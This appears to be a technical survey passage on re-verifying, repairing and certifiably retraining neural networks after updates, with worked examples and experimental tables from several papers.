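When retraining has made a property false, the verifier can stop at the first counterexample, so the order in which it checks the leaves affects how long it takes. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Olive, a successor to IVAN that uses the old tree to choose this order. Olive starts with leaves where the old proof had a low bound, because those came closest to failing. It also gives priority to leaves deep in the tree, where more ReLUs are fixed, so the bounds are tighter and an apparent counterexample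 is more likely to be real. One version always follows this ranking, while the other sometimes tries lower-ranked leaves in case the old tree is a poor guide to the new network.

Zhang and colleagues made 15 altered networks from five originals by quantising them or removing some of their weights, and posed 1,445 local robustness problems on digits and CIFAR-10 images. Olive was clearly faster than IVAN when a counterexample existed and about as fast when the property held. This is useful for continual retraining, because forgetting should make properties fail more often than mild quantisation does.

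### Why learned conflicts don't survive retraining

Elsaleh and colleagues reuse more of an old proof than IVAN does, but only while the network stays the same. Their verifier records *conflicts*, which are combinations of ReLU signs for which it has shown that no counterexample exists. They prove that a conflict carries over to a second problem on the same network if the second problem's input set and set of forbidden outputs each lie inside those of the first.

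The small network shows why the weights mustn't change if conflicts are to be reused. At k = 4.5, the verifier finds no counterexample with x1 − x2 at least zero and records this as a conflict. At k = 6, the corner (0.6, 0.4) is such a counterexample. A verifier that kept the old conflict would skip that half of the square, prove the other half and report a false property as proved. IVAN avoids this error because it reuses only the list of cases and proves each one again.

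Learned conflicts can still speed up a single round of re-verification, since the round may involve many related problems about the same new network. In the spacecraft loop, Marabou divided hard problems into smaller input sets, and passing conflicts down to these cut the average time from 84.1 seconds to 43.9, a factor of 1.92. In the search for the largest harmless disturbance, the average fell from 315.6 seconds to 233.5, a factor of 1.35, and the verifier finished 185 images in time, up from 160. After the next retraining, the verifier has to collect conflicts again from scratch.

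### Verifying a network that learns while in use

Some networks keep learning after release. A robot's network for predicting how people move may adapt to the person in front of it. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) proposes verifying such a network after every update, before anything else uses its output. The verifier splits the input set into smaller pieces and computes interval bounds on each. Splitting and bounding took up to 99.4 per cent of the running time in the experiments, so the proposed methods try to avoid both.

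The first way to save computation is to reuse the pieces of the input set from the previous verification. The verifier only recomputes their bounds, and it makes new splits only if it can no longer prove the property for enough of the input set.

The verifier can often skip the recomputation as well by using an *interval network*, whose weights are ranges instead of numbers. Interval bound propagation works on it much as before, and the resulting output bounds hold for every choice of weights within the ranges. In the small network, let k be anywhere between 1 and 3.9. Then k·h2 lies in [0, 0.78], and y is at least 0.8 − 0.78 = 0.02. This calculation covers every update that keeps k in that range, including the values above 3.67 that fit the new example. If an update moves a weight outside its range, the verifier builds another interval network around the current weights. Wider ranges cover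 more updates but loosen the output bounds, so the proof may fail. Wei and Liu leave training unconstrained and check whether the weights stayed within the ranges. A trainer can instead fix the ranges beforehand and force every update to stay within them.

If only the last layer changes, the verifier can store the bounds on the values entering that layer and recompute only the final step.

For their main test, Wei and Liu used a four-layer network with 100 neurons per hidden layer to predict a person's next three velocities from the last three. The property limits the predicted speeds and accelerations. They updated the network by gradient descent at each of 100 time steps, with a low learning rate of 0.001.

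| Layers updated | Method | Average time (seconds) | Share of input set proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | From scratch | 11.55 | 93.70% |
| All | Old pieces | 3.90 | 93.67% |
| All | Old pieces, interval network | 0.43 | 93.14% |
| Last only | From scratch | 11.40 | 94.38% |
| Last only | Old pieces | 3.94 | 93.69% |
| Last only | Old pieces, last layer recomputed | 0.47 | 93.69% |
| Last only | All of these together | 0.12 | 93.67% |

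The times fall by factors of about 27 and 94. On an image classifier, keeping the old pieces and using an interval network cut the average time from 74.8 seconds to 7.8.

As the last column shows, the verifier never proved the property for the whole input set, even when it started from scratch. Wei and Liu estimated the proved share by drawing random points, and the remaining 6 or 7 per cent may contain counterexamples. The experiment therefore measures how fast the verifier can renew a partial proof. A user who needs a proof for the whole set would have had to reject all of these networks or give the verifier more time.

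Wei and Liu's updates were also tiny. By their measure, no layer changed by much more than 0.0005 in one step. They set the width of the interval ranges to five times the largest change, and their speed-ups fell when they made the weights change faster. Training on a new task takes thousands of steps, and the weights would probably leave such ranges early on. But if nobody uses the network until training ends, only the final weights need a proof.

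### Proof transfer between similar networks

*Proof transfer* is meant for cases where many properties share most of their proof. A *proof template* is a region of values at an inner layer for which the verifier has already shown that the remaining layers give the right label. To prove another property, the verifier propagates the new input set only as far as that layer. If all the resulting values lie inside the template, the proof is finished.

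Suppose an attacker can repaint a small patch anywhere on an image. Each position of the patch is a separate property to verify, and one template may cover many positions. After retraining, the verifier has to prove the template again because the later layers have changed, but that one new proof can then cover all those positions.

According to Ugare and colleagues, Fischer and others introduced templates in 2022 to share proofs between properties of one network. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic extended them the same year to carry proofs from one network to another. Their method works with incomplete verifiers and covers only properties involving patches, geometric changes such as rotation, and changes to a limited number of pixels. Elsaleh and colleagues say the method is meant to certify several approximate versions of a network, so it too was built for mild changes to the network.

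### Bounding the difference between two networks

*Differential verification* analyzes the old and new networks together and bounds how far their outputs can differ on an input set. If the bound is smaller than the margin by which the old network satisfies a property, the new network satisfies it too. ReluDiff (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced the idea, and a follow-up, NeuroDiff, made it work on larger networks.

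Bounding the difference between the two networks directly gives much tighter bounds than verifying each network and subtracting the results. When retraining changes k from 1 to 2 in the small network, interval bounds put the old output in [0.6, 1.2] and the new one in [0.4, 1.2]. Subtracting these ranges shows only that the change lies in [−0.8, 0.6]. But the two networks share h1 and h2, so the change is exactly −h2, which lies in [−0.2, 0]. If the old proof gave the exact minimum of 0.8, the new output must be at least 0.6, which is also its exact minimum, whereas interval bounds on the new network alone give only 0.4.

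In a deeper network, the verifier tracks the difference layer by layer, as the general bound in the last section does. But it keeps a range for each neuron over the given input set, rather than a single length per layer, and it can split that set when the ranges are too wide.

Comparing the new network with the old one also helps when nobody has written down a property but the old network has a good record. The trainer can require that the new outputs stay within a set distance of the old ones on a region where nothing should change. If retraining is supposed to change the outputs there, the bound will be too large to prove much, and the verifier has to check the new network without relying on the old one. Ugare and colleagues regard incremental verification and this kind of comparison as complementary, since an incremental verifier could speed up repeated comparisons of one network with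 many altered versions.

### Mild changes and new tasks

The experiments that measured speed-ups for changed weights made the changes by rounding weights, removing some of them, adding random noise, or taking small training steps on the same task. None of them retrained a network on a new task, which is when catastrophic forgetting occurs. The guarantee from a sound incremental verifier doesn't depend on how much the weights have changed, because the verifier proves the property for the new weights.

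The time savings depend on how well the old tree fits the updated network, and IVAN's slowdowns under 10 per cent noise suggest that retraining could erase them. Those slowdowns are only a rough guide, because retraining, unlike noise, tends to move the weights in directions that harm old tasks, and so may change the network more than noise of the same size. But if a property concerns a part of the input set that the new task hardly touches, the old tree could still fit well. A trainer who can't tell in advance can run an incremental verifier and an ordinary one side by side and take the first answer, which at worst doubles the computation.

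Adding new classes also makes verification harder. Suppose a verified digit network learns to recognise letters, and the old property required the score for "7" to beat the scores for the nine other digits. The score for "7" now has to beat the letter scores too. The old proofs don't bound the letter scores, so that part of the property needs a proof from scratch.

### When rules require a new assessment

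Regulators also have to decide when a changed model needs another assessment, and both the United States and the European Union make exceptions for changes planned in advance. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device can include a predetermined change control plan in its marketing submission. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one. In the EU, once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies such a system. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes don't count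 as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Neither text requires a mathematical proof, but a provider could include re-verification in its plan as a test that every update has to pass.

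## Can a lost property be repaired after retraining?

Repairing a network means making the smallest change to its retrained weights that restores the property while preserving what the network learned from the new task. Going back to the old weights would also restore the property, but it would erase that learning.

On the small network at k = 6, the property fails in a thin triangle at the corner (0.6, 0.4), where the output is −0.2. To repair this, the trainer can lower k, or keep k at 6 and add a constant, called a *bias*, to the output. The table shows two sizes of each repair. The new example (0.7, 0.4) keeps its label B as long as its output isn't positive.

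| Weights | True minimum on the square | Interval minimum | Output at the new example |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 6, no repair | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| k = 4.9 | 0.02 | −0.18 | −0.37 |
| k = 3.9 | 0.22 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| k = 6, bias 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| k = 6, bias 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

Every repair in the table restores the property and keeps the new example in class B. But interval bound propagation can't prove the property for k = 4.9 or for a bias of 0.25. It needs k below 4 or a bias above 0.4, so a trainer who has only this weaker verifier must make a larger repair, which leaves the new example closer to changing its label.

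The bias of 0.25 is a much smaller change than lowering k by 1.1, but it can do more damage elsewhere. Both neurons output zero where x1 is at most −|x2|, which is a quarter of the plane. The network's output there is also zero, which means class B, so any positive bias moves all of those inputs to class A. Lowering k to 4.9 changes labels only in a wedge about two degrees wide. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the distance between two networks as the probability that their predictions differ, and estimates it by the difference in accuracy. Most repair methods instead minimise the change in the weights, which is easier to compute but may not keep the change in behaviour small.

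### Correcting chosen points

A verifier normally takes the weights as given and searches for a bad input. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) instead fix an input that the network gets wrong and search for weights that correct the error. If only one layer may change, the values entering that layer are known, so the unknown weight changes can serve as the inputs of a new, smaller network. An existing verifier can then decide whether any change of size at most δ corrects the error, and repeating the check with different values of δ finds the smallest change to within a small tolerance.

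The last layer is the easiest case. At the corner (0.6, 0.4), h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.2. If the weight on h1 changes by u and the weight on h2 by v, the output becomes −0.2 + u + 0.2·v. If the trainer measures a change by its largest entry, the smallest repair raises both weights by just over 1/6. If the trainer adds up the entries instead, the smallest repair raises only the weight on h1, by just over 0.2, because h1 is five times as large as h2 at this corner.

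Goldberger and colleagues tried both measures on a digit-recognition network with 150 hidden neurons and 97 per cent accuracy, and the choice of measure made a large difference to the accuracy that remained. The network had been trained to give fixed, odd labels to 100 special images, called watermarks, which let an owner recognise a copied network. They computed the smallest change to the last layer that alters the label of one watermark, which is the same calculation as a repair at one point. Minimising the largest change to any single weight left an average accuracy of 87 per cent. Minimising the sum of the changes left 94 per cent on average but only 56 per cent in the worst case. For five watermarks at once, the averages were 59 and 86 per cent respectively, and changing all 100 under the first measure left 5 per cent. Removing behaviour that someone trained in on purpose may reduce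 accuracy more than fixing an ordinary fault, but some of these changes destroyed most of the network's accuracy even though they were provably minimal.

Changing several layers together can make the repair smaller. In *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, Refaeli and Katz (2021) cut the network into parts, propose new values at the cuts, and solve a single-layer problem for each part. In their worked example, the smallest change to one layer has size 2.21, while a change to two layers has size 2.11. Because they can't try all of the infinitely many possible values, their program runs until a time limit and returns the smallest change it has found, which may not be the smallest possible.

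Both methods guarantee the right answer only at the listed points. On the small network, correcting the corner corrects the whole square, because the corner is the square's worst point. In a larger network, the trainer doesn't know which point is worst, and that point may move when the weights change.

### Correcting whole regions

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) presents a method that can repair a network's behaviour at infinitely many points at once. The method reduces repair to *linear programming*, which means minimising a linear function under linear inequalities, and fast solvers exist for this.

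Changing a weight in an inner layer is difficult because it affects both the values that neurons pass on and which ReLUs are switched on, so the output can respond in a complicated way. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by giving the network two copies of its weights. The first copy keeps the old weights and only determines which ReLUs are on, while the second computes the values. If the repair changes a single layer of the second copy, the output at any given input depends linearly on the change. Repairing the network at finitely many points is then a linear program, for smooth activation functions as well as for ReLU.

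Repairing a region relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides it into pieces and is linear on each. The first copy determines the borders between pieces, so the repair can't move them. A linear function on a piece with flat sides has its minimum at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. On the small network, the line x1 = x2 cuts the square into two triangles, whose corners are the four corners of the square. The output is 0.8 at (0.4, 0.4), 1.2 at (0.6, 0.6) and 1 at (0.4, 0.6) for any k, and 1 − 0.2k at (0.6, 0.4). A linear program that can change only k and must leave a margin of 0.02 returns k = 4.9. With this k, checking the four corners proves the property for the whole square.

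The solver either finds the smallest change to the chosen layer that restores the property or proves that no change to that layer can. A failed fine-tuning run doesn't prove that repair is impossible, because the training settings may simply have been poor.

However, the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of input dimensions, and in practice the method handles regions of one or two dimensions. ACAS Xu has five inputs and a digit image has 784. The postcondition must also be a list of inequalities that all hold. Property 3 doesn't have this form, since it requires some advisory to be preferred to "clear of conflict" without specifying which. A trainer would have to choose that advisory in advance, which makes the property stricter than necessary. Repairing an inner layer also produces a network with two sets of weights, whose output can jump at the border between two pieces. Repairing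 the last layer avoids this and leaves an ordinary network.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tried the method on three networks. The accuracy column gives the loss, in percentage points, on ordinary inputs outside the repair.

| Network | Weights | What the repair had to correct | Accuracy lost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, photographs in nine classes | 727,626 | 752 photographs | 5.3 | 8.5 minutes |
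| Handwritten digits | 88,010 | 100 lines from a clear image to a foggy one | 2.4 | 10.9 minutes |
| ACAS Xu | 13,350 | 10 two-dimensional slices | 0 | 21 seconds |

Such networks commonly mislabel these photographs, and SqueezeNet had labelled only 18.6 per cent of them correctly. The figures in the table are for the layer where repair reduced accuracy least. Of the ten layers, repair succeeded in seven, was proved impossible in two, and timed out in one. Trying all ten in sequence took over four hours. Fine-tuning the whole network until it labelled every photograph correctly reduced its accuracy by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings.

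On the digits, the comparison with fine-tuning is less one-sided. The repair raised accuracy on other foggy images from 19.5 to 62.4 per cent. Fine-tuning with good settings raised it to 79.5 per cent in under two seconds and lowered accuracy on clear images by 3.2 points, though other settings lowered it by 31.4 points. Fine-tuning may therefore suit a trainer who only wants better average accuracy, but it gave no proof about the lines.

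In the ACAS Xu result, repairing the network on ten slices did not make the whole property hold. The network had violated property 8, which allows only two of the five advisories in certain situations. After the repair, it was correct on all ten slices and at 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples outside them, but it still violated the property at the other 290.

### Searching among the neurons held responsible

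Sun and colleagues give up the guarantee so that their tool, CARE, can handle a wider range of properties. CARE first looks for the neurons that cause the fault by setting a neuron's value artificially and averaging the effect on the output. On the small network, forcing h2 to zero makes the output positive on the whole square, which suggests that the fault lies in the weights around h2. CARE then adjusts the weights of the top tenth of the hidden neurons by particle swarm optimisation, a random search in which many candidate settings move toward the best ones found so far. The search stops after 100 rounds, or after ten in a row without improvement, and CARE rejects a repair that lowers accuracy too much.

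CARE can work on properties that concern averages, such as men and women receiving a favourable prediction about equally often, or the absence of a *backdoor*, a hidden pattern that makes the network give an attacker's chosen label. Sun and colleagues report that CARE cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from over 98 per cent to below 1 per cent, and reduced violations of safety properties to below 1 per cent of the inputs examined.

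That last figure does not show that the property holds. The small network at k = 5.1 would easily pass a limit of 1 per cent, even though the property is false there. A sound verifier still has to check any network that CARE produces, and if it finds a counterexample, the search has to start again.

### Looping through counterexamples

A trainer can use any method that corrects individual points to try to repair a whole property. Goldberger and colleagues start with one counterexample, compute the smallest change to a single layer that corrects it, and verify the result. If the verifier finds another counterexample, they return to the original network and compute the smallest change to the same layer that corrects all the counterexamples found so far. When the verifier finds none, the property is proved, and no smaller change to that layer would have been enough.

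The repair loop may never finish. Goldberger and colleagues ran it on an ACAS Xu network with a known fault and stopped it after several days, while the verifier was working on the third modified network. They had changed only one weight in each of the first two rounds and two in the third. But the counterexamples were far apart, so the fault was probably broad.

Slow verification is one reason for such a failure. Another, which can occur even in the small network, is that the repairs make too little progress. The verifier may return any counterexample, not necessarily the corner. If it keeps returning points near the edge of the failing triangle, each repair lowers k a little less than the one before, and k may never get below 5. Requiring a margin at every listed point prevents this. With a margin of 0.01, each round lowers k by at least 0.05, because h2 never exceeds 0.2 on the square,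 so the loop ends within 21 rounds. A similar argument covers larger networks if some repair achieves the margin everywhere, but the limit on the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of weights that may change.

Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, train on the counterexamples instead of computing a minimal change. In each round:

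1. The verifier returns up to 50 counterexamples.
2. For each one, a solver finds the closest output that satisfies the property, and this becomes the target for training.
3. The program samples 20 more points around each corrected example and keeps those that satisfy the property.
4. Training starts again from random weights on the enlarged dataset.

Because of its last step, this method replaces the network rather than repairing it. It also needs the original training data, which a trainer in continual learning may not have.

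They tested the loop on networks with 54 to 100 hidden neurons that score how appropriate a robot's actions are. The first property required mopping the floor to get the lowest score when a child is within 0.6 metres. The second compared the scores for mopping near a person and near an animal. All 30 runs ended with a proof. Runs for the first property took 16 to 65 rounds, and the test error went from 0.059–0.066 at the start to 0.061–0.067 at the end. For the second, twelve of the fifteen runs needed at most 11 rounds. The other three needed 62, 97 and 136, and the longest took over 14 hours and raised the error from 0.060 to 0.161. Some rise was to be expected because 2.7 per cent of the data contradicted that property.

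Zavatteri and colleagues use learning theory to argue that, with high probability, the loop ends. The argument seems incomplete, because the theory they cite only bounds how often a trained network is wrong, and a network that is rarely wrong can still have counterexamples.

Even when such a loop ends, it can undo the new learning. On the small network, training on the new example and one copy of the corner leads to a k of about 5.7, as before, and the verifier rejects it. If the verifier returns the corner again and the trainer adds a second copy, the sum of the losses is smallest at a k of about 3.1. The property holds there, but the output at the new example is 0.17, so the network no longer fits the example it was retrained to learn. Giving the corner 1.5 times the weight of the new example would have satisfied both, but the loop has no step that finds this weight.

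### Repair or prevention?

The best argument for repair is that it needs no control over training. Engineers can repair a network that someone else trained, without having its training data. They can also fix violations of a property that nobody had thought of before the fault appeared. Prevention has to start before retraining, with the properties already written down.

Repair works best on a narrow fault in a network that is otherwise good. Refaeli and Katz assume that the original network is mostly correct, and two of the networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired had 93.6 and 96.5 per cent accuracy on ordinary images before repair. Catastrophic forgetting often leaves a network mostly wrong on the old task, especially in class-incremental learning. A repair would then have to teach the old task again, and there is little reason to expect a small weight change to do that. None of the experiments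 by Goldberger and colleagues, Sotoudeh and Thakur, or Zavatteri and colleagues repaired a property that training on a new task had broken.

A repair can also break a second property. Suppose that at k = 6 the trainer has proved that every point within 0.05 of the new example, in each coordinate, belongs to class B. Of these points, (0.65, 0.45) is the closest to failing, with an output of −0.1. Lowering k to 4.9 raises that output to 0.12, and a bias of 0.25 raises it to 0.15, so either repair puts the point in class A. For both properties to hold, the output must be positive at (0.6, 0.4) and at most zero at (0.65, 0.45). No choice of k and bias can achieve this, because the output at (0.65, 0.45) is always 0.1 higher, so the trainer has to change other weights. Prevention would meet the same conflict during training, when all the weights can still adapt.

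With a linear program, the trainer can guard against such side effects by adding the new examples and the corners of every other protected region as constraints. Solving the program either finds a change to the chosen layer that satisfies all the constraints or proves that none exists. With the other methods, the trainer has to verify every property again after the repair.

Pham and Sun favour prevention because they consider repair hard. They define the ideal repair as the one that minimises the sum of squared weight changes while every link of every certificate holds, and call solving for it "challenging and often impractical". As a last resort, they still use a limited form of repair that adjusts biases with the help of the stored bounds. Accuracy fell from 86.2 to 85.2 per cent in the one ACAS Xu network that needed it.

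## Can stored proofs steer the retraining?

A certificate records the range in which each neuron's value has to stay for the proof to hold. A trainer can therefore use it during retraining to keep the network inside those ranges. Pham and Sun presented a method built on this idea, *certified continual learning*, at ISSTA 2024, a software testing conference in Vienna. It has four stages:

1. Start from a copy of the old network, with extra neurons if the new task needs them.
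2. Draw a few inputs from each precondition, label them with the old network, and add them to the new training data.
3. Train with a penalty for leaving the certificates' ranges.
4. Check every certificate. If one fails, verify its property again, and if that fails too, adjust biases until the certificate holds.

The first three stages only make the properties more likely to survive, so the guarantee comes entirely from the fourth, which establishes which properties hold for the final weights.

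### Samples from the precondition

The samples replace old data that the trainer may no longer have. Pham and Sun draw them uniformly from the precondition. The old network provably satisfies the postcondition on all these inputs, so its labels can't violate the property. For local robustness, every sample gets the label of the image at the centre. For property 3 of ACAS Xu, a sample can get any advisory except "clear of conflict".

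They draw five samples for each ACAS Xu network and ten per certificate elsewhere. They advise against many more, because the samples don't follow the distribution of real data and could change the network's behaviour in other places.

On the small network, the new example (0.7, 0.4) pushes k upward, but ten samples from the square make a large difference. The combined loss, averaged over all possible draws, is smallest when k is about 4.8, just below the limit of 5 at which the property becomes false. However, a trainer makes only one draw, and an unlucky one could leave the property false, because samples with x1 below x2 don't restrain k, since h2 is zero there.

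If the network gains neurons, Pham and Sun add connections from old neurons to new ones but none in the other direction. The new neurons can then use old features without changing them. No certificate covers the new neurons, which start with random weights.

### What the penalty does

With xⱼ for the training inputs, including the samples, and Φᵢ for the certificates, training minimises

L + α · Σᵢ Σⱼ ρ(xⱼ, Φᵢ)

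Here L is the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Pham and Sun define ρ(x, Φ) as zero if x doesn't satisfy the precondition φ⁰. Otherwise, it adds up how far the values at each layer are from satisfying that layer's constraint. For a neuron with value v and stored range [a, b], this distance is

- 0, if v lies between a and b;
- (v − (a + b)/2)², if it doesn't.

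When the network has new neurons, the loss gets a third term, β · Σ (w⁰ − w)², summed over the old weights. This is elastic weight consolidation with every weight treated as equally important. Both α and β were 0.001 in the experiments.

Because of the condition on φ⁰, the penalty applies to almost none of the new data. New images of the digits 5 to 9 differ from each old image of a 3 by more than 0.01 in at least one pixel. The ACAS Xu networks learned from inputs that satisfy the precondition of another property, number 10. Its postcondition is the opposite of property 3's, so no input can satisfy both preconditions unless the two properties contradict each other. In these experiments, the penalty therefore acted mainly on the synthetic samples, which already had their own term in L. It adds a constraint on the inner neurons at those few points.

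The distance also jumps at the edge of the range. On the small network, the stored range of y is [0.6, 1.2], with midpoint 0.9. At y = 0.6 the distance is zero, and just below 0.6 it is 0.09. The slope is zero inside the range, so the distance doesn't affect gradient descent as a value approaches the edge. Once the value is outside, the slope moves it toward the midpoint, but only until it is back inside. Measuring the distance to the nearest end of the range would avoid the jump.

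A sample may also be inside the stored range when other points in the region are not. At (0.55, 0.45), y is 1 − 0.1k, which stays in the range until k reaches 4, but the corner (0.6, 0.4) leaves it at k = 2.

With α at 0.001, the penalty hardly affects the small network even when the corner is one of the samples. At k = 6, the new example pushes k up more than 200 times as hard as the penalty on the corner pushes it down. If the penalty were the only restraint, k would settle at about 21. The penalty can have more effect in a real network, where it adds up over every neuron in every layer, but it is still one term in the loss, so it guarantees nothing.

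If a new example lies inside a property's precondition and its label contradicts the property, no penalty can resolve the conflict. Pham and Sun acknowledge that the properties may then be impossible to satisfy. Someone has to decide whether the label or the property is wrong.

### Checking and verifying again

After training, the program checks each certificate layer by layer. If a check fails, it runs the verifier DeepPoly on the new weights and updates the certificate if the proof succeeds.

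On the small network with k = 4.8, the check fails because interval bounds only show that y is at least −0.16. DeepPoly can still prove the property because it keeps linear relations between neurons. On the square, h2 is at most (x1 − x2 + 0.2)/2, so y is at least x1 + x2 − 2.4·(x1 − x2 + 0.2). This simplifies to 3.4·x2 − 1.4·x1 − 0.48, which is at least 0.04 on the square.

Because Pham and Sun's program stores only DeepPoly's intervals, a check can fail even when no weight has changed. For the original network with k = 1, DeepPoly's lower bound on y is 0.7, but the stored ranges of h1 and h2 give a bound of only 0.6. When a check fails, the program verifies the property again, which keeps the method sound but takes verifier time.

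### Clipping the biases

If the new proof fails too, the last resort is *clipping*, which changes only biases. Suppose the certificate requires a neuron's value to lie in [a, b], and the previous layer's stored ranges imply that the neuron's weighted sum without the bias lies in [m, M]. The bias must then be at least a − m and at most b − M. The program sets it to the midpoint of these limits.

Clipping is appealing because it needs no search. Each link of the certificate involves only one layer, and each neuron has only one bias, so the program can treat the neurons one at a time. When several certificates restrict the same neuron, its bias must satisfy all of them.

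A bias shifts a range without narrowing it, so no bias can fit [m, M] inside [a, b] if [m, M] is wider. On the small network at k = 6, the weighted sum lies in [−0.4, 1.2] and the certificate requires [0.6, 1.2], so the bias would have to be at least 1.0 to meet the lower bound and at most 0 to meet the upper bound.

However, the certificate is stricter than the property. The property only requires y to be positive, so the upper limit of 1.2 is unnecessary. Pham and Sun use a tool from logic to look for such unneeded restrictions.

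### Craig interpolation

Suppose a statement P implies a statement Q. A *Craig interpolant* is a statement C that meets two conditions:

- P implies C, and C implies Q;
- C uses only variables that occur in both P and Q.

An interpolant C keeps the part of P that matters for Q. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) explains how verifiers use interpolants to split a program in two. P describes everything up to a certain line and Q states that the rest runs correctly, so C is a condition on the variables at that line that is enough to prove the rest. For a program with a loop, C is only a candidate invariant, because it may not stay true each time the loop repeats. An ordinary layered network has no loops, so this problem does not arise.

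For clipping, P is the certificate's constraint on the last layer and Q is the postcondition. Pham and Sun work through one ACAS Xu network that lost property 3 in retraining. The network has five output neurons. Neuron 0 scores "clear of conflict" and neuron 2 scores a weak right turn. None of the five neurons has a permitted bias.

The postcondition requires at least one advisory to outscore "clear of conflict". In the certificate, neuron 0, the score for "clear of conflict", is at most 1.7532, and only neuron 2 has a lower bound above that, at 2.0411. The solver, MathSAT, therefore returned the interpolant "neuron 2 is at least neuron 0 plus 0.288", which proves the postcondition regardless of the other three neurons' ranges.

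Neuron 0 can therefore go lower than its stored range allows, and neuron 2 can go higher. The program moves neuron 0's lower bound and neuron 2's upper bound outward, each by K times its size, which doubles them at the default K = 1.

| | Neuron 0 (clear of conflict) | Neuron 2 (weak right turn) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored range | [−3.3497, 1.7532] | [2.0411, 2.3862] |
| Weighted sum without bias | [−3.2225, 2.8899] | [0.7049, 2.4317] |
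| Limits on the bias | at least −0.1272, at most −1.1367 | at least 1.3362, at most −0.0455 |
| Relaxed range | [−6.6994, 1.7532] | [2.0411, 4.7724] |
| New limits on the bias | [−3.4769, −1.1367] | [1.3362, 2.3407] |
| New bias (midpoint) | −2.3068 | 1.8385 |

The second row follows from the first and third. With the new biases, the network satisfies property 3, and its accuracy falls from 86.2 to 85.2 per cent.

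The midpoints change the network more than the proof requires. Neuron 0 now stays below 0.584 and neuron 2 above 2.543, a gap of about 1.96, but the interpolant requires only 0.288. Biases of −1.1367 and 1.3362, the limits nearest each other, would have kept exactly the old gap. Because a bias acts on every input, the excess also favours weak right turns over "clear of conflict" in situations unrelated to property 3.

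The midpoint rule may also explain why, as Pham and Sun report, accuracy fell rapidly as K grew and levelled off after K = 3. A larger K moves the midpoints outward, and at K = 3 they would be −5.66 and 4.22. It also widens the permitted ranges, but that should do no harm, since every bias that was permitted before still is. Pham and Sun recommend raising K gradually and stopping as soon as the property holds. By the arithmetic above, a K of 0.6 would have been enough here.

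On the small network, clipping undoes the new learning. Doubling the upper limit to 2.4 permits biases from 1.0 to 1.2. The midpoint, 1.1, raises the output at the new example from −0.7 to 0.4, which moves the example from class B to class A. Even the smallest permitted bias would change the class. The stored lower limit of 0.6 is also stricter than the property requires. Lowering it to 0.02 would permit a bias of 0.42, which leaves the new example in class B.

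### What the soundness theorem covers

Pham and Sun prove that every certificate that remains after clipping is valid. The program takes the certificates one by one, and when it finds no bias that satisfies a new one along with those already accepted, it drops the new one and reverses the changes made for it. The theorem would still be true if the program dropped every certificate, so a user has to check which ones are left. The order can matter, since a certificate accepted early may rule out a later one. If the program can't restore a property that the user needs, Pham and Sun advise training a new network from scratch.

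The proof also depends on every link holding, including those in the earlier layers, but Pham and Sun clip only selected output neurons because clipping further back could reduce accuracy more. The limits on an output bias depend on the stored ranges of the last hidden layer, so they are wrong if retraining has pushed hidden values out of those ranges.

Suppose retraining moves k to 6 and also raises the weight of x1 in the second neuron from 1 to 1.5. A program using the stored range of h2, [0, 0.2], would conclude that a bias of 0.45 makes y at least 0.05. But at the corner (0.6, 0.4), 1.5·x1 − x2 is 0.5, so h2 is 0.5, above its stored limit of 0.2, and y is −1.55. Checking the first layer would expose the error. A trainer can avoid it by computing new ranges for the hidden layer with a sound verifier before clipping, or by verifying the whole network again afterwards.

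New output neurons raise a similar problem because the old certificate doesn't bound their scores. The program has to verify local robustness again, even if none of the old weights have changed.

### Four experiments with one retraining

Pham and Sun tested the method on four kinds of network, using a computer with a six-core processor and no graphics card.

- **ACAS Xu.** They trained 45 networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and 42 of them satisfied property 3. They retrained these 42 for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on inputs from the precondition of property 10.
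- **MNIST.** A network with three hidden layers of 25 neurons learned the digits 0 to 4. They proved local robustness at 25 random test images, with a radius of 0.01. They then doubled every hidden layer, added five outputs and trained on the digits 5 to 9.
- **CIFAR-10.** The design was the same for colour photographs, with five old and five new classes, hidden layers of 250 neurons and a radius of 0.001. They chose the smaller radius because this network was less accurate and less robust.
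- **Census.** An income classifier had individual fairness proved for ten records. They retrained it on cases in which a change of gender altered its prediction, which a testing tool had found.

The table compares five ways of retraining. "Plain" uses only the new data. "Samples" adds the synthetic samples, while "old data" instead adds a fifth of the original training data. "Full" is the whole method, and the last column is the whole method plus the old data. Times are in minutes and seconds.

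| | Plain | Samples | Old data | Full | Full and old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: properties kept, of 42 | 37 | 41 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Accuracy (89.6% before) | 89.3 | 89.5 | 90.8 | 89.4 | 90.7 |
| Training time | 1:17 | 1:19 | 1:29 | 1:24 | 1:32 |
| MNIST: properties kept, of 25 | 0 | 25 | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| Accuracy (98.8% before) | 46.9 | 75.3 | 93.0 | 74.7 | 93.2 |
| Training time | 1:12 | 1:11 | 1:23 | 1:13 | 1:24 |
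| CIFAR-10: properties kept, of 25 | 0 | 25 | 4 | 25 | 25 |
| Accuracy (65.3% before) | 37.0 | 29.6 | 46.8 | 33.0 | 39.8 |
| Training time | 7:26 | 7:35 | 8:39 | 7:57 | 9:07 |
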